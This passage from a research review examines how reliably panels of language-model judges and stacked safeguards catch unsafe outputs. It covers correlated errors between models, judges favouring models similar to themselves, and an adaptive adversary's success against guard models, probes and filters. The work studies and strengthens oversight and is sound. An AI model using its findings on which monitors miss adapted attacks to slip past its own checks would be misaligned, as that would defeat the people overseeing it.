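Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured whether superficial cues, such as an apologetic tone or the order of the two replies, could change a verdict when the content was the same. The three chosen models resisted these cues better as a jury than individual judges generally did. Two of them had opposite preferences about order, so their votes tended to cancel out. But both favoured apologetic replies and could outvote the third, which almost ignored apologies, so the jury remained sensitive to that cue. An operator couldn't simply have used the third model alone,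 because it was one of the two judges that agreed least with people. The result probably overstates a little how well the jury resists such cues, because the researchers chose its members using the same tests.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a study of replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. They collected 64 replies from four models to 16 messages based on published case descriptions. Three judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help.

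The researchers measured agreement with the answers that two human raters had settled on, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The jury's majority vote scored 0.74, above the members' average of 0.66 but no better than Gemini alone. The two raters' separate answers had a kappa of 0.80 with each other.

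A difference of 0.01 is not meaningful with only 16 messages. Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the overall figure doesn't show. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or added to a delusion. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two raters had no clinical training, so the low figure may partly reflect the difficulty of the question.

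Larger panels don't necessarily do better. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risks, compared a panel of five judges with all ten trios drawn from it, using 243 labelled cases. The full panel was right 76.5% of the time and the best trio 78.4%. The two best trios both combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and *AURA-Eval* presents this as evidence that mixing vendors helps. But the best trio beat the full panel by only about five cases, which could easily be chance. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that a panel of nine gave no meaningful gain over its best member on general questions.

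A panel that only matches its best member can still be useful, because an operator without labelled cases doesn't know which member is best. In the psychosis study, choosing Kimi alone would have given a kappa of 0.56, whereas the jury gave 0.74. This protection against a poor choice matters less to an operator who can label a few hundred cases.

### When one member is too lenient

A panel can also give worse verdicts than a good judge would alone. Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue in *aipsy-judge* that averaging judges' ratings is unsafe when one judge consistently overlooks serious failures. They had three models rate 3,000 replies from chatbots acting as mental-health supporters, companions or coaches. When a user was in crisis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 31% of replies as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 27% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 10%. On a five-point scale, Gemini also scored replies by Google's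 model almost a full point higher than the other two judges did.

In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm and the chatbot did not bring in outside help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for its handling of the crisis. The panel's average score was above 3, and the study counts only scores below 2.5 as failures, so an alarm based on the average would not have gone off.

Mixing providers doesn't prevent this. Averaging reduces error when the members' mistakes are independent and their scores are as likely to be too high as too low. If one member is always lenient about the most dangerous cases, it makes the panel's average more lenient on those cases.

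Averaging looks better in the study's own figures than in its argument. A psychologist rated 173 of the replies, and the next table compares the judges' scores with those ratings using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Mean of the three judges' results | Best judge | Panel's averaged scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
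| Crisis handling | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Boundary safety | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Advice safety | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Affective complexity | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Tone consistency | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The panel beat the typical judge on all six measures and the best judge on two. It trailed the best judge by the widest margin on crisis handling, where a mistake could matter most, but that result comes from about 11 replies. The best judge also varied from one measure to the next, so no single model could have matched the "best judge" column on all six.

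Keeman and Keeman weight the judges differently for each measure. For crisis handling, they give Gemini a weight of 10% and the other two 45% each. This changed the panel's average error from 0.26 points too lenient to 0.14 points too strict. However, they already had the psychologist's ratings when they chose the weights, so this is not an independent test. The psychologist also works for their lab and helped design the rating scale. The lab is releasing its own judge as an alternative to panels.

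The any-flag rule avoids this problem, but one overcautious member can send reviewers many false alarms. When the three judges assessed whether a user was in crisis at all, across 173 rated replies, Claude raised 15 alarms that the psychologist did not, and GPT-5.4 mini raised five. Claude missed two crises that the psychologist had identified, and GPT-5.4 mini missed three.

If all the members share a bias, neither averaging nor voting will remove it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models from different companies scored AI-generated diagnoses on criteria that included patient safety. The models agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers corrected for this by calibrating the jury against 300 expert scores, which they could also have done with a single model.

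### A five-model vote that matched people

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that accept sound and images as well as text, reports the most favourable figure for a panel. Five language models from different companies voted on whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the input, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal. On 500 replies that three people had also labelled, the panel's majority vote matched the human majority 92.2% of the time, averaged over the three questions.

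The figure was 89.6% for whether the reply was harmful, the judgment that matters most for safety monitoring. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements they examined to borderline severity or cultural context, and only 13% to plain mistakes by the models.

Pan and colleagues don't compare the majority vote with a single judge, but the most it can have helped can be calculated from their figures. When judging harm, the five models were unanimous on 65.8% of replies, split four to one on 22.6% and split three to two on 11.6%, so the average judge agreed with the majority about 91% of the time. If the 500 labelled replies are typical, the vote was at most nine percentage points more accurate than the average judge, and it may have been no better.

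Split votes also help identify cases for human review. Pan and colleagues send every three-to-two vote to a person. A single judge gives no such signal unless it also reports its confidence. But unanimous mistakes still get through without review.

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a majority vote consistently had higher precision than individual judges at detecting unfaithful answers. Precision doesn't measure how many bad answers the panel misses, and majority voting tends to raise it by reducing false alarms. The study also checked its jury against another language model rather than against people.

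### When one objection is enough

Under the any-flag rule, a panel accepts an output only if every member approves it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, using database queries written by language models. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases, so correctness didn't depend on any model's opinion. The six models that wrote the best queries for 82 tasks then judged all 492 queries the six had written, including their own. Ullah and Serwadda tested every possible panel of one to six of these models.

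The researchers scored each jury by Youden's *J*, which for a monitor is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best single judge scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

The best juries of two and three did slightly better than the best single judge. Juries of four or five let through few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones, as expected under the any-flag rule. The judges gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could not adjust thresholds to compare juries at the same false-positive rate. The judges also differed so much in strictness that part of the gain may come from pairing a lax judge with a stricter one.

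A jury's performance depended on which models it included as well as how many. Juries that included the two strongest models often ranked near the top, and those with weaker models near the bottom. Results also depended on which model had written the query. The strongest judge scored above 0.8 on queries written by Code Llama, while Code Llama scored about 0 on its own queries. However, five of the six models had solved almost every task, so few queries were wrong, and the rates at which juries accepted wrong queries are uncertain.

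Leong's test of added classifiers also used the any-flag rule. One added classifier caught 46 of 49 prompts, and two or three caught 48. The prompts came from 100 attempts to alter a prompt so that one particular classifier would score it as safe. These 49 ended up with a safe score, including two that the classifier had scored as safe from the start.

The first classifier therefore missed all 49 prompts by design, while no one had adapted them to fool the other three. These conditions are close to the best case for adding a monitor. Odd-looking text alone doesn't explain the alarms, because the one based on Llama Guard went off for 76% of prompts with deliberate changes but only 12% with random changes of the same length. However, the prompts were chosen because they fooled one classifier, so the test can't show how well the group would catch unsafe outputs that are hard for every member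 to detect.

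## Measurements of shared errors between language models

The jury experiments measured how well panels vote, but they can't explain why panels rarely beat their best member. To test whether shared errors are the cause, researchers give many models the same questions with known answers and record which ones each model gets wrong. Few of the questions concern safety, but some of these studies cover hundreds of models, far more than any test of monitors.

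### Separating shared errors from shared accuracy

A measure of shared error has to correct for accuracy, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each were right only half the time, their results would match on 50%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so random choice among them would give 33% agreement, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most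 of which have ten options, random choice would give 13% agreement, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the more accurate models may tend to choose a wrong answer that is close to the right one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an existing measure called error consistency. It compares *c*, the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong, with *e*, the share expected from their accuracies if they err independently:

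(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

For the two models with 90% accuracy, *e* is 82%. If their results match on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not just its top choice.

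A safety monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong in only one way on a given case, so two wrong monitors always agree and Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any pair. Their results show how similar models' mistakes are, but not how often models fail on the same case. CAPA can still be used for these monitors, because for yes-or-no answers without probabilities it reduces to error consistency.

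### Developer, design and capability

Kim and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of several features. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

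Some pairs of models made similar errors for no apparent reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who buys monitors from two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors on both of their benchmarks. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

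However, more similar errors don't necessarily mean more joint errors. By the formula for two monitors, a pair that each miss 20% of unsafe cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, jointly miss 8.8%. If each misses 5% and the correlation is 0.5, they jointly miss 2.6%. Greater similarity reduces the benefit of better models but rarely eliminates it.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report that 15 models grouped by capability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped the models by raw agreement, so the most accurate models would have grouped together even if their errors were independent.

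Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks included rating essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. From each of seven datasets, the researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50% expected from how often they gave that wrong answer elsewhere. For a second model of Jev's type, made by Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

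These errors are an extreme sample, but they are the ones that matter in a cascade, because the first stage doesn't pass on high-confidence cases. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades that started with Jev and passed uncertain cases to one of the fast models, none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

### Judges that favour similar models

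A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks may approve them. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

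The preference extended beyond models from a judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and the link remained after controlling for the accuracy of the models being marked (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Goel and colleagues note that they can't establish a cause, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

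Kim and colleagues show how a judge's scores can favour some models even when the judge has no preference among them. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had made the same mistake, and a right answer counted as wrong if the judge had got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

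Neither study tests whether a monitor lets through more unsafe outputs from a similar model. The closest evidence comes from the mental-health test by Keeman and Keeman, in which Gemini gave Google's model unusually high scores.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how much information a panel of nine language models provides. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and the most common answer counted as correct.

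Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the Kish formula. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli then simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. Their majority vote was right 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single judge. The study repeated the comparison on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on two tasks that involve choosing the better of two explanations (AlphaNLI) or the better of two replies (RewardBench).

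| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge using the same questions that scored it, which slightly inflates its score. But with 1,000 questions, luck can't plausibly explain a 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

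An average panel of five judges was worth 1.96 independent judges, and adding the last four raised this by only 0.22. Mixing model families helped little, since the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

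Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

More complex ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. Dawid–Skene estimation did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the main test, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Neither method recovered more than 11% of the gap on any of the four tests. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, recovered 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

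That is less encouraging than Balasubramanian and colleagues' test on toxic comments, where modelling the dependence between judges clearly helped. Correlated votes may still contain usable information on some tasks, but an operator would need labelled cases to check this.

Kohli concludes that question difficulty explains little of the shortfall. Sorting the questions into three levels of difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall on the main test, and sorting them into ten levels accounted for 13.5%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a question is hard if many of the programs fail on it, and that kind of difficulty can explain all of the correlation. The result therefore suggests that language models often find different questions hard than people do, which would make the models' shared errors difficult for people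 to predict.

### Larger juries of one model

Repeated runs of one model share even more errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran the same judge one, three and five times on 419 pairs of replies from a benchmark designed to mislead, and took the majority verdict. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one run to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The total gain of about eight pairs could be due to chance.

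Errors in different runs of a Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges. MiniMax models varied more from run to run, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five runs were equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

Yang and colleagues predicted the juries' accuracy well with a corrected formula that gives each case its own probability that a run will judge it correctly, much as Eckhardt and Lee gave each input its own difficulty. On the misleading benchmark, the formula's typical error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a formula that assumes independence. An operator could use the same approach to estimate how much additional runs would improve accuracy before paying for them. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent.

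### Two models that accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues measured something closer to two monitors missing the same unsafe output. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their main measure is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept as true. If the claim is "this output is safe", false agreement is the share of unsafe outputs that both models miss.

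The claims came from five public datasets on subjects such as number comparisons, common misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers got each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and from a probe trained on its activations.

At the usual threshold, two models' text answers had a false agreement of 30.2%, but this was partly because the models said "Yes" too readily. The researchers therefore adjusted each text threshold so that it accepted as many claims as the corresponding probe. False agreement was then 13.3% for text and 9.1% for probes. The formula for joint misses splits each figure into two parts:

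| Part of false agreement | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected from the error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes shared fewer errors because each made fewer errors, even though the correlation between their errors was slightly higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for text. A second type of probe gave a similar total, 8.8%, although its errors were clearly more correlated than those of the matching text answers.

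The probes were trained on labelled claims, an advantage the text answers lacked. Training both probes in a pair on the same examples could also have made their errors more alike. But training them on separate halves of the examples hardly changed the correlation for one type of probe, reduced it slightly for the other, and left false agreement unchanged.

The study compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers. It did not test a probe paired with a text-reading monitor, so it does not show whether that combination, which some developers use, fails less often than two monitors of the same type.

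Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The effect was small partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The cross-family pairs also included some less accurate models that had no relatives in the study, but leaving these out did not increase the benefit.

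Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator could gain far more by measuring particular pairs than by simply choosing models from different families. Choosing from different families may still help with some judges, since Apollo Research found error correlations of up to 0.78 within a family.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires the right answers, which operators rarely have for live traffic. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error.

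Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. Their false agreement is 10%, and an observer can tell from the contradictions that it is at least 6%. In the other four, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". These answers are consistent, so an observer who doesn't know which number is larger can't tell whether both models are right or both are wrong.

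The method can't rule out more false agreement than the contradictions reveal. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without labels or further assumptions, contradictions give the best possible lower limit on false agreement, and the only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. In their tests with adjusted thresholds, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, they revealed 5% to 77%, and the share was lowest where the probes produced few contradictions.

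An operator could try the same check on safety monitors by asking separately whether an output is safe and whether it is unsafe. Two monitors that answer yes to both questions have made a shared error. The check misses the shared error an operator most needs to find, where both monitors confidently answer that a harmful output is safe and that it is not unsafe. It also requires exactly one of the two statements to be true, which may not hold for borderline outputs.

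Contradictions can't reveal which of the remaining agreements are wrong, so the researchers also ranked those agreements for review. The simplest method prioritised the claims about which at least one probe was least confident. Among the top 10% of jointly accepted claims in this ranking, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A classifier trained to recognise false agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 on its original dataset but about 0.64 on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's.

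### How much applies to safety monitors

Models' errors may be more or less correlated on safety judgements than on exam questions and sentence pairs. Sharing a written policy might make monitors' errors more alike, while training on different examples might make them less alike. There are few direct measurements. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports moderate correlations between the verdicts of several models that judged whether attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training had succeeded. These correlations don't measure shared errors, since two judges that were always right would also have perfectly correlated verdicts.

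Fact-checking is closer to safety monitoring, because a judge that accepts a false claim resembles a monitor that passes an unsafe output. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in true claims to make them false, then showed them to three small models from different developers. The models' misses had an average correlation of 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names.

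To exclude claims that were too obscure, Zhou and Lin then counted only the false claims that GPT-4o correctly rejected. All three models accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. For changed names, the rate was 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate. The multiple is larger for names, even though the models shared fewer of these errors, because the expected rate was so low.

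The shared misses disappeared when the same models received a trusted reference for each claim. On a separate set of 190 false scientific claims, references also cut unanimous misses from ten to none, although some correlation remained between individual models' errors. These results suggest that much of the overlap came from facts that none of the models knew. Using much larger models didn't solve the problem, since a panel of them unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 claims.

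### Wrong labels and ambiguous questions

Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty labels or questions rather than model errors. If a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and ambiguous questions have a similar effect. Of the five Colombian law questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with more than one human rater, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those items.

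In Kohli's study, 36 of the 51 questions that all nine judges missed were among the third of questions on which human annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators gave the same "wrong" answer as the panel. Many of these cases are better described as minority opinions than as blind spots.

But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the human answers to each question. Only ambiguity could make these simulated people err together. On the main test, ten of them were equivalent to 5.8 independent voters, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 by the Kish formula, compared with 0.39 for the models. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters. Gorbett and colleagues also found clear correlations on simple factual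 statements with almost no labelling errors.

### Average members, best members and dissenters

Like most of the safety juries, Kohli's panel beat its average member but did not meaningfully beat its best one. The average member was right 67.5% of the time on the main test. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, almost ten points better than the average model but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.5%.

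Nearly all of these comparisons use majority votes, so they are a poor guide to the any-flag rule, which misses an unsafe output only when every model misses it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the law questions. In Kohli's main test, the best judge was wrong on 28% of the questions, but all nine judges were wrong on the same question only 5% of the time.

The any-flag rule can catch an error that only one judge notices, but it may also cause many false alarms. In Zhou and Lin's results for claims with changed numbers, a majority of the three models accepted 43% of the false claims and 58% of the true ones. Requiring all three to accept a claim, which is equivalent to blocking on any flag, reduced these rates to 20% and 27%, so the panel rejected 73% of the true claims.

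## Layered safeguards against an adversary who adapts

No one was trying to fool the models in those measurements, but attackers do try, and they can adjust to the safeguards they meet. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* was the only earlier study Yang found that measured how failures correlate within a stack of defences. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals put seven safeguards around two open language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, and attacked the safeguards one at a time, in selected pairs and all together. They published the study in August 2026 and revised it in November, and the revision reversed one of its main results.

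Five of the safeguards can block an input: a guard model, a probe on an early layer of the protected model, another on a middle layer, a likelihood filter that blocks text to which the model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly filter that blocks text with odd surface features. The guard model also checks the reply.

The other two safeguards change how the model answers. A refusal-priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the input and refuses or complies according to the majority. Any safeguard in the full stack can stop an answer, so the stack follows the any-flag rule.

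The adversary knew which safeguard it faced and adjusted its inputs to get past it. It tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs against each safeguard. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered and a language model graded the answer as harmful.

### Three questions about failing together

Attacking two safeguards separately and comparing the requests that got through answers only one of three questions that Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish.

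Suppose an adversary wants answers to ten harmful requests and faces a filter and a guard model. It gets seven requests past the filter and, in a separate attack, five past the guard. Four of the same requests get past each safeguard, but the adversary used different inputs for the filter and the guard.

To find out whether any single input gets past both safeguards, a tester could run all twelve successful inputs through both. The guard might catch all seven that the adversary had adjusted to the filter, and the filter might catch four of the five adjusted to the guard, so only one input would get past both. The formula for joint misses applies here because it assumes that both monitors see the same case.

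The adversary could also attack the assembled pair, adjusting each input to both safeguards at once, and get three requests through. That is more than one because the adversary now searches for inputs that pass both safeguards, which it had no reason to do before. It is fewer than four because for some requests it may find none. With other safeguards the number could exceed four, because the attack is partly random and a request that failed in a separate attack may succeed on another try. A safeguard that changes the input can also have this effect, since it changes what later safeguards receive.

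Correlations between safeguards' failures are easy to misread, as the study's test shows. When the researchers ran 800 of the adversary's inputs through every safeguard around Vicuna, the failures of the likelihood filter and the early probe were perfectly correlated because neither blocked anything and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven inputs, the middle probe 30 and the guard 786.

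A monitor can block many inputs yet prevent little harm. When the middle probe guarded Llama-2, it blocked 514 of 800 inputs, but almost none of those would have produced a harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar problem without an adaptive adversary. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, all caught a larger share of the requests that the protected model refused than of those it answered. One guard model's catch rate was more than six times as high on the refused requests.

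### A correlation of 0.62 with no safeguards

Two safeguards may fail on the same requests because the protected model readily answers those requests. To measure how much correlation this produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times on Vicuna without any safeguard. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to be clearly higher than that before it could be attributed to the safeguards.

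No pair had a correlation clearly above 0.62. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise. The three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The six pairs with the guard had correlations of 0.11 or less, but the guard let so little through that there were hardly any failures to correlate.

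A correlation near 0.62 means the safeguards don't fail independently, but the experiment can't link their shared failures to anything they have in common. Without the control, the same numbers would look like strong evidence of shared blind spots. The August version ran each safeguard only once, so it had no such control, and it described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

The researchers also estimated how much of the correlation comes from the requests. To hold Eckhardt and Lee's "difficulty" constant, they compared the safeguards on requests that were equally easy to get past the unprotected model. On Vicuna, the average correlation for pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of it. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the correlation fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty explained 34%.

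Difficulty clearly matters, but the share it explains also depends on the method and the adversary. A second method gave 83% on Vicuna, and a second adversary lowered the first method's figure to 48%. Yang, who used no adaptive adversary, attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses of language-model judges to difficulty, depending on which other monitors defined a hard case and whether "review" counted as a catch.

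When two safeguards fail together, the operator's remedy depends on the cause. If they fail because the model readily complies with certain requests, replacing one weak safeguard with another may change little. Training the model to refuse those requests might help more.

### How much each safeguard helped

The table shows how often each adversary got a harmful answer from Vicuna, and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. The benchmark's harmless prompts were written as counterparts to its harmful ones, so they are harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary traffic is.

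| Safeguard | First adversary succeeds | Second adversary succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

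Against the first adversary, the guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, the aggregator cut it from 74% to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

Some of those five had done well in easier tests. The middle probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests when they were undisguised, and the likelihood filter blocked every input from a simpler attack that did not adapt. But neither blocked any of the 100 inputs that the first adversary had tailored to it.

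The second adversary works differently and made about a thirtieth as many tries. That probably explains why it did worse than the first against most safeguards, but it did much better against the guard, succeeding 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of its attempts on the guard still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard seems to have added very little. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard if, as in the first test, attacks on a safeguard started from inputs already developed against the unprotected model. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the first adversary, was the most effective safeguard against the second.

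A safeguard's value also depended on the model it protected. On the same inputs, the aggregator cut attack success from 76% to 54% on Vicuna but made no real difference on Llama-2, where the rates were 15% without it and 17% with it.

### Attacking the whole stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately might predict how well a stack of them will perform by counting the requests that got past every one. The next table compares that prediction with the results of the first adversary's attack on the full stack around Vicuna.

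| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

We can learn little from the full stack, because the guard alone left almost no room for improvement. Without the guard, the six layers let through 57% of attempts, more than the 47% predicted from measuring each layer separately but less than the best single layer let through. None of the four pairs did better than its better member alone. On Llama-2, the six layers let through 6.3%, more than both the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that the best single layer let through.

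Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but much of it could instead come from randomness in the attack. Each run against the unprotected Vicuna succeeds on about 74% of requests, but two runs with a correlation of 0.62 both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests that succeeded in both runs would therefore show seven points of protection even with no safeguard in place. The gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. A prediction for six layers combines six separate attacks, so each request has more chances to fail in one of them by luck and be counted as blocked. Whatever the cause, predictions made this way overstate how safe a stack of layers is.

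The August version had found the opposite. Results from separate attacks predicted that 19% of requests would get past the six layers, but the attack on the assembled stack got none through because it never found an input that all six would accept. Among other changes, the revision reset the thresholds, which the researchers had originally set on the same harmless prompts they used to measure refusals. When they used outside data instead, attack success against the token-anomaly filter alone rose from 35% to 64%. So the same six safeguards can look impenetrable or weak depending on how the tester sets up the experiment.

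A stack can also look better than one monitor because it flags more. Karne tested combinations on 344 harmful requests that a model refused in one version but answered in another. The best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108, but the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. At a rate of 1.8%, the best single monitor missed 116.

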